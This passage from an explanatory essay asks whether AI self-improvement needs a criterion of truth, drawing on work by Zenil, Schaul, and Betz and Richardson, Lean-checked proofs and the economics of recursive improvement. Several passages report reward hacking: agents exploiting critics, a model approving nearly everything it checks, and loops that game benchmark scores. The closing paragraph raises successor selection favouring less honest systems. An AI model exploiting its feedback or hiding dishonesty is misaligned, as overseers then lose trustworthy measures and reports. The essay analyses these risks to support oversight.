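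The theorem on entropy decay also concerns a model that imitates all its outputs, good and bad. In a remark, Zenil discusses a model that trains only on the outputs it judges correct, but he proves no theorem about it. He expects a learned judge to collapse in the same way, and a fixed measure to fail because the model will find ways to exploit it. The model that approved almost every item on its own checklists is evidence for this, as are the models that gave the same answer to every problem. But Qwen3-4B wrote better stories after training on the verdicts of a frozen copy of itself, so his prediction doesn't always hold, at least over a few hundred training steps.

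Zenil's own solution weakens the case for step 5. He proposes that systems search for the shortest program that could have produced the data. Given the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, such a system might infer "print the even numbers" and predict 10 and 12, which it has never seen. Zenil argues that a preference for short programs could keep a system accurate even as α falls to zero, if the world follows simple laws. This preference isn't a test of truth, because many longer programs also produce 2, 4, 6, 8 and one of them might be right. If Zenil is correct, a built-in preference that only tends to favour true explanations can support self-improvement.

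### Socratic learning

Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic about closed systems. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) describes a hypothetical agent inside a system that receives nothing from outside. An observer outside the system judges the agent's performance but can't send it feedback, so the agent has to learn from a substitute for that feedback within the system, such as a reward function or a critic.

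Schaul argues that the agent could master any skill if its feedback is informative and stays aligned with the observer's judgement, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough memory and computing power. He calls the process Socratic learning when the agent works in language and its outputs become its later inputs. As an illustration, he asks what a circle of philosophers might have produced by now if they had talked undisturbed for thousands of years.

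Schaul's most concrete example is a system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The system consists of an agent, a list of theorems and conjectures, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The agent earns a point for each new proof of a listed statement that Lean accepts. It can also propose and prove lemmas, smaller results that help with later proofs. As its stock of lemmas grows, it can prove more of the listed statements, and it might eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis. Schaul notes that mathematics avoids most of the problem of feedback because a program can check the proofs.

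In other subjects, the feedback also has to be aligned with the observer's judgement. A closed system can't get this alignment from the observer while it runs, so the designers have to build it in at the start. If they make a mistake, the agent can't fix it by learning, because learning changes the agent's behaviour to fit the feedback, not the feedback itself.

Schaul thinks no current way of training language models would be enough for recursive self-improvement. Next-token prediction is based on real text, but it doesn't measure what people want from a model and can't take the model beyond its training data. Human ratings do, but a system that depends on them isn't closed. A reward model trained on those ratings can run without people, but the agent may learn to exploit it.

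He proposes replacing the single critic with many "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with its own rules and score. A "meta-critic" would assess how training on each game affects the agent, and keep the games that help overall. Judging whether a month of debating practice has helped is probably easier than scoring every sentence of every debate. But this only makes the problem easier, because the meta-critic has to be aligned too.

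Schaul and Zenil disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they draw the system's boundary differently. Schaul puts Lean inside the closed system, while Zenil would count Lean's results as an outside signal. Both would expect the agent to learn from Lean, and to run into trouble if its only feedback came from a critic it could fool.

Current systems also depend on standards that people fixed in advance. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes several examples. STaR trains a model to reason by having it attempt problems with known answers, then training it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, chooses its own tasks and stores the skills it learns as small programs, but it never changes how it learns.

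Liu and van der Schaar expect such fixed procedures to become less useful as agents improve or move to new subjects, and they want agents to evaluate and revise their own learning. This would help if an agent could recognise that a procedure had stopped working. But an agent that can revise its standards can also lower them, as Command R7B did when it learned to approve nearly everything. Liu and van der Schaar also warn that agents may learn to exploit their rewards, and call for oversight that develops along with the agents.

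### Three meanings of "criterion"

Step 5 sounds plausible partly because "criterion of truth" can mean an infallible test, a signal from outside the model, or any signal that correlates with truth. Lean comes close to an infallible test of whether a formal proof is valid. A user's rating comes from outside the model, but a user may rate a confident error highly. Agreement among a model's own answers is an internal signal that correlates with truth on many questions.

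A weak signal is enough for some improvement. Suppose a model writes 1,000 statements, half of them true, and a filter passes 70% of the true statements and 50% of the false ones. It keeps 350 true statements and 250 false ones, which raises the share of true statements from 50% to 58%. A second filter of the same quality, with errors unrelated to those of the first, would keep 245 true statements and 125 false ones, raising the share to 66%. Running the first filter again would change nothing, because it has already passed all the remaining statements.

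Each independent filter multiplies the odds of truth by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. After n filters, the odds are

true : false = 1.4ⁿ : 1

Ten such filters would raise the share of true statements to about 97%, even though each is weak alone, but only about 14 of the 500 true statements would pass all ten. A system trained on the statements that passed would have accurate data but little variety, which is why Schaul requires broad coverage as well as good feedback.

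Fully independent filters are hard to find. If the second filter copied the first one's verdict half the time, the share of true statements would rise only to 61%. Even models from different companies make some of the same errors, as GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did on share-index values. Adding more language models as judges would therefore help less than the formula implies.

A single filter can also help repeatedly if the model writes new statements each time, depending on the kind of errors the filter makes. Suppose that after each round of training, the model writes true and false statements in the same proportions as those the filter kept. If the filter makes random errors and stays equally accurate, the model's accuracy rises from 50% to 58%, then to 66%, 73% and 79%. If the filter always passes the same kinds of false statement, the model learns to write only what the filter accepts,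 and its accuracy stays at 58% because the filter has nothing left to reject.

This is the same distinction between scattered and systematic errors that mattered in majority-vote training. Self-improvement doesn't need an infallible test, and some improvement is possible without new signals from outside. But to keep improving, a model needs either a signal whose errors have no pattern it can learn or a supply of new signals with different errors. Experiments and measurements are especially useful because their results usually don't depend on the model's mistaken beliefs.

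A model's internal signal of correctness also depends on information from outside the model. Gemma can recognise some of its trivia errors without outside help because people who knew the facts wrote its training text. If step 5 means only that information about the world has to enter the system at some point, it is hard to dispute, and it applies equally to people.

### Do people have a criterion of truth?

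We could check a test of truth on statements we already know to be true, but we would need some other way of knowing that they are true. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion, which goes back to the ancient sceptics. Roderick Chisholm, who revived it in the twentieth century, thought we should start with particular things we know and derive our criteria from them, though he admitted that this assumes what the sceptic doubts.

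The makers of the first thermometers faced a practical version of this problem, because they had no accurate thermometer to check theirs against. They started with the sensations of hot and cold, compared instruments with one another and looked for events that always seemed to happen at the same temperature, such as water boiling. With better instruments, they found that water's boiling point depends on air pressure, so they had to correct that standard. They never had an infallible test, but temperature affected their instruments regardless of what they believed about it.

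If self-improvement required an infallible criterion of truth, human science would be impossible. People do get steady feedback from the outside world, though. For example, someone who misremembers where a door is will walk into the wall. A language model that trains only on its own text gets no such feedback. This is the difference between it and people, who don't have an objective criterion of truth either.

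People also improve their beliefs by making them fit together. Philosophers use the term reflective equilibrium for adjusting principles and particular judgements until they agree. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) tested whether a language model could do something similar by training on its own text.

A model might become inconsistent after learning from consistent people. Suppose it learns from three people who each rank three tennis players by height. From tallest to shortest, the first person's order is Ann, Beth, Cara, the second's is Beth, Cara, Ann, and the third's is Cara, Ann, Beth. Two people think Ann is taller than Beth, two think Beth is taller than Cara, and two think Cara is taller than Ann. A model that follows the majority on each question will therefore give answers that can't all be true, although each person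 is consistent.

Betz and Richardson simulated 120 societies, each with 5 to 25 authors who wrote in a simple artificial language about the order of up to 200 items. They trained a separate model on each society's texts. The models' beliefs roughly followed the share of authors who held each view, and some models violated up to a fifth of the tested constraints on a consistent order.

Each model then went through 600 rounds of self-training, in which it started from statements it strongly believed and wrote texts that tended to draw out their consequences. Sometimes it wrote a statement that it had previously considered false, and training on that statement changed its beliefs. In one group of models, inconsistencies fell from about 15% to less than 4%. Further training on the authors' texts brought no comparable improvement, so the gain came from working out consequences rather than from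 extra training.

This is good evidence that a model can make its beliefs more coherent without outside help, at least in a very simple language. It isn't evidence that the beliefs became truer, because the experiment didn't define a correct order. A model could rank all 200 players in reverse order of height without contradicting itself, even though every comparison it made would be wrong.

Coherence is still correlated with truth under some conditions. At least one belief in an inconsistent set must be false, so an inconsistency means the model has an error somewhere. If most of its beliefs are true, changing one that conflicts with many others will usually be an improvement. If most are false, the same procedure could remove a true belief because it conflicts with the false ones. People have the same problem. A committed conspiracy theorist, for example, may reject a true claim because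 it doesn't fit their other beliefs.

### Proof checkers

The clearest recent successes come from mathematics, where a program can check a finished proof. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten open problems, found by an internal version of its model Astra. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into the proof language Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that each problem had been open for at least ten years and that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof.

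A model has much less need to judge its own work when Lean checks its proofs. Even if only one attempt in 100 is correct, Lean can identify it. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem but didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. Without this number, outsiders can't calculate the model's success rate, but that doesn't affect whether the ten proofs are correct.

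Proofs written in ordinary mathematical language are harder to check. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians intended. If a translation mistakenly adds the assumption that a number is positive, for example, Lean may accept a valid proof of an easier problem. Lean also doesn't assess whether a theorem is interesting, so a system rewarded for every new theorem could fill its library with trivial ones.

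### AI research on AI

Recursive self-improvement depends more directly on whether AI systems can do AI research than on whether they have an objective criterion of truth. Much of this research has a measurable result, such as how quickly a model trains or how well it scores on a test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code from a chatbot to using agents that write and edit whole files.

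Willison (2026) reproduced a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. Spending indicates how heavily researchers use the agents, but it doesn't measure how much better the resulting models are.

A good measure doesn't guarantee progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% had taken them about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The Decoder reported in August 2026 that the models had made only small contributions. They could time every attempt, which gave them what Sutton calls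 evaluation, so a missing criterion of success can't explain the result. They probably lacked good enough variation, in Sutton's terms.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. Several researchers have remarked that agents can contribute to frontier research by themselves, but so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. If so, early gains may come quickly and then slow down because the remaining improvements are harder.

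Whether AI research becomes self-sustaining depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. In a simple loop with two links, a 10% improvement in AI might raise research output by 5%, which might improve AI by another 6%. The elasticities are then 0.5 and 1.2, and their product is 0.6, so the improvements shrink from 10% to 6% to 3.6% and add up to about 25%. If the product were above 1, each improvement would be larger than the one before.

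Cunningham and colleagues estimate, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. It points out that a system could cross the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid below it. Fast progress in 2026 is therefore not enough to show that AI's self-improvement is self-sustaining.

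Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities, because AI systems might get better at optimising AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work. An imperfect criterion would probably fail in this way. A loop that rewards higher benchmark scores will raise those scores, but whether it also makes the system more capable depends on how closely scores and capability are related.

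### Subjects without a quick check

Most subjects have some way of testing claims, but the tests differ greatly in speed and in what they miss.

| Subject | Usual check | Time for one check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Proof checker | Usually seconds to hours | A formal statement that differs from the intended problem |
| Software | Tests | Usually seconds to hours | Faults that no test covers |
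| Training methods for AI | Trial run | Minutes to months | Methods that work only on small models |
| Medicine | Clinical trial | Often years | Rare or delayed side effects |
| History and biography | Documents | Hours to years | Errors that the documents share, and events nobody recorded |
| Long-range forecasts | Waiting | Decades | What would have happened after a different choice |
| Ethics and literature | Human judgement | Minutes to centuries | Biases that the judges share |

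A system that trained itself wherever it could check its work would improve fastest in the subjects where answers are easiest to check. According to The Decoder, it is still unclear how far discovery systems can extend beyond programming, games and other tasks with clear tests. Better reasoning might also help in other subjects, but self-training on logic puzzles produced only slight gains on other tasks.

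Many ordinary hallucinations also concern facts that a model has no quick way to check internally. A proof checker can't establish where a minor painter was born, for example. A model with a search engine can look for a document that gives the birthplace. This provides an outside signal, though the document may be wrong. If no such document exists, further self-training can't supply the fact.

There is also no reliable test of whether a new AI system is honest. A system that builds its successor can measure how quickly the successor writes code and how many problems it solves. It can't measure honesty in the same way, because current lie detectors, as Cooney found, can't support confident claims about what a model believes. If successors are chosen only by what can be measured, the process could favour a less honest one that scores higher. Anthropic warns that if AI systems can fully build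 their own successors, people's methods for monitoring them and shaping their behaviour will matter more.
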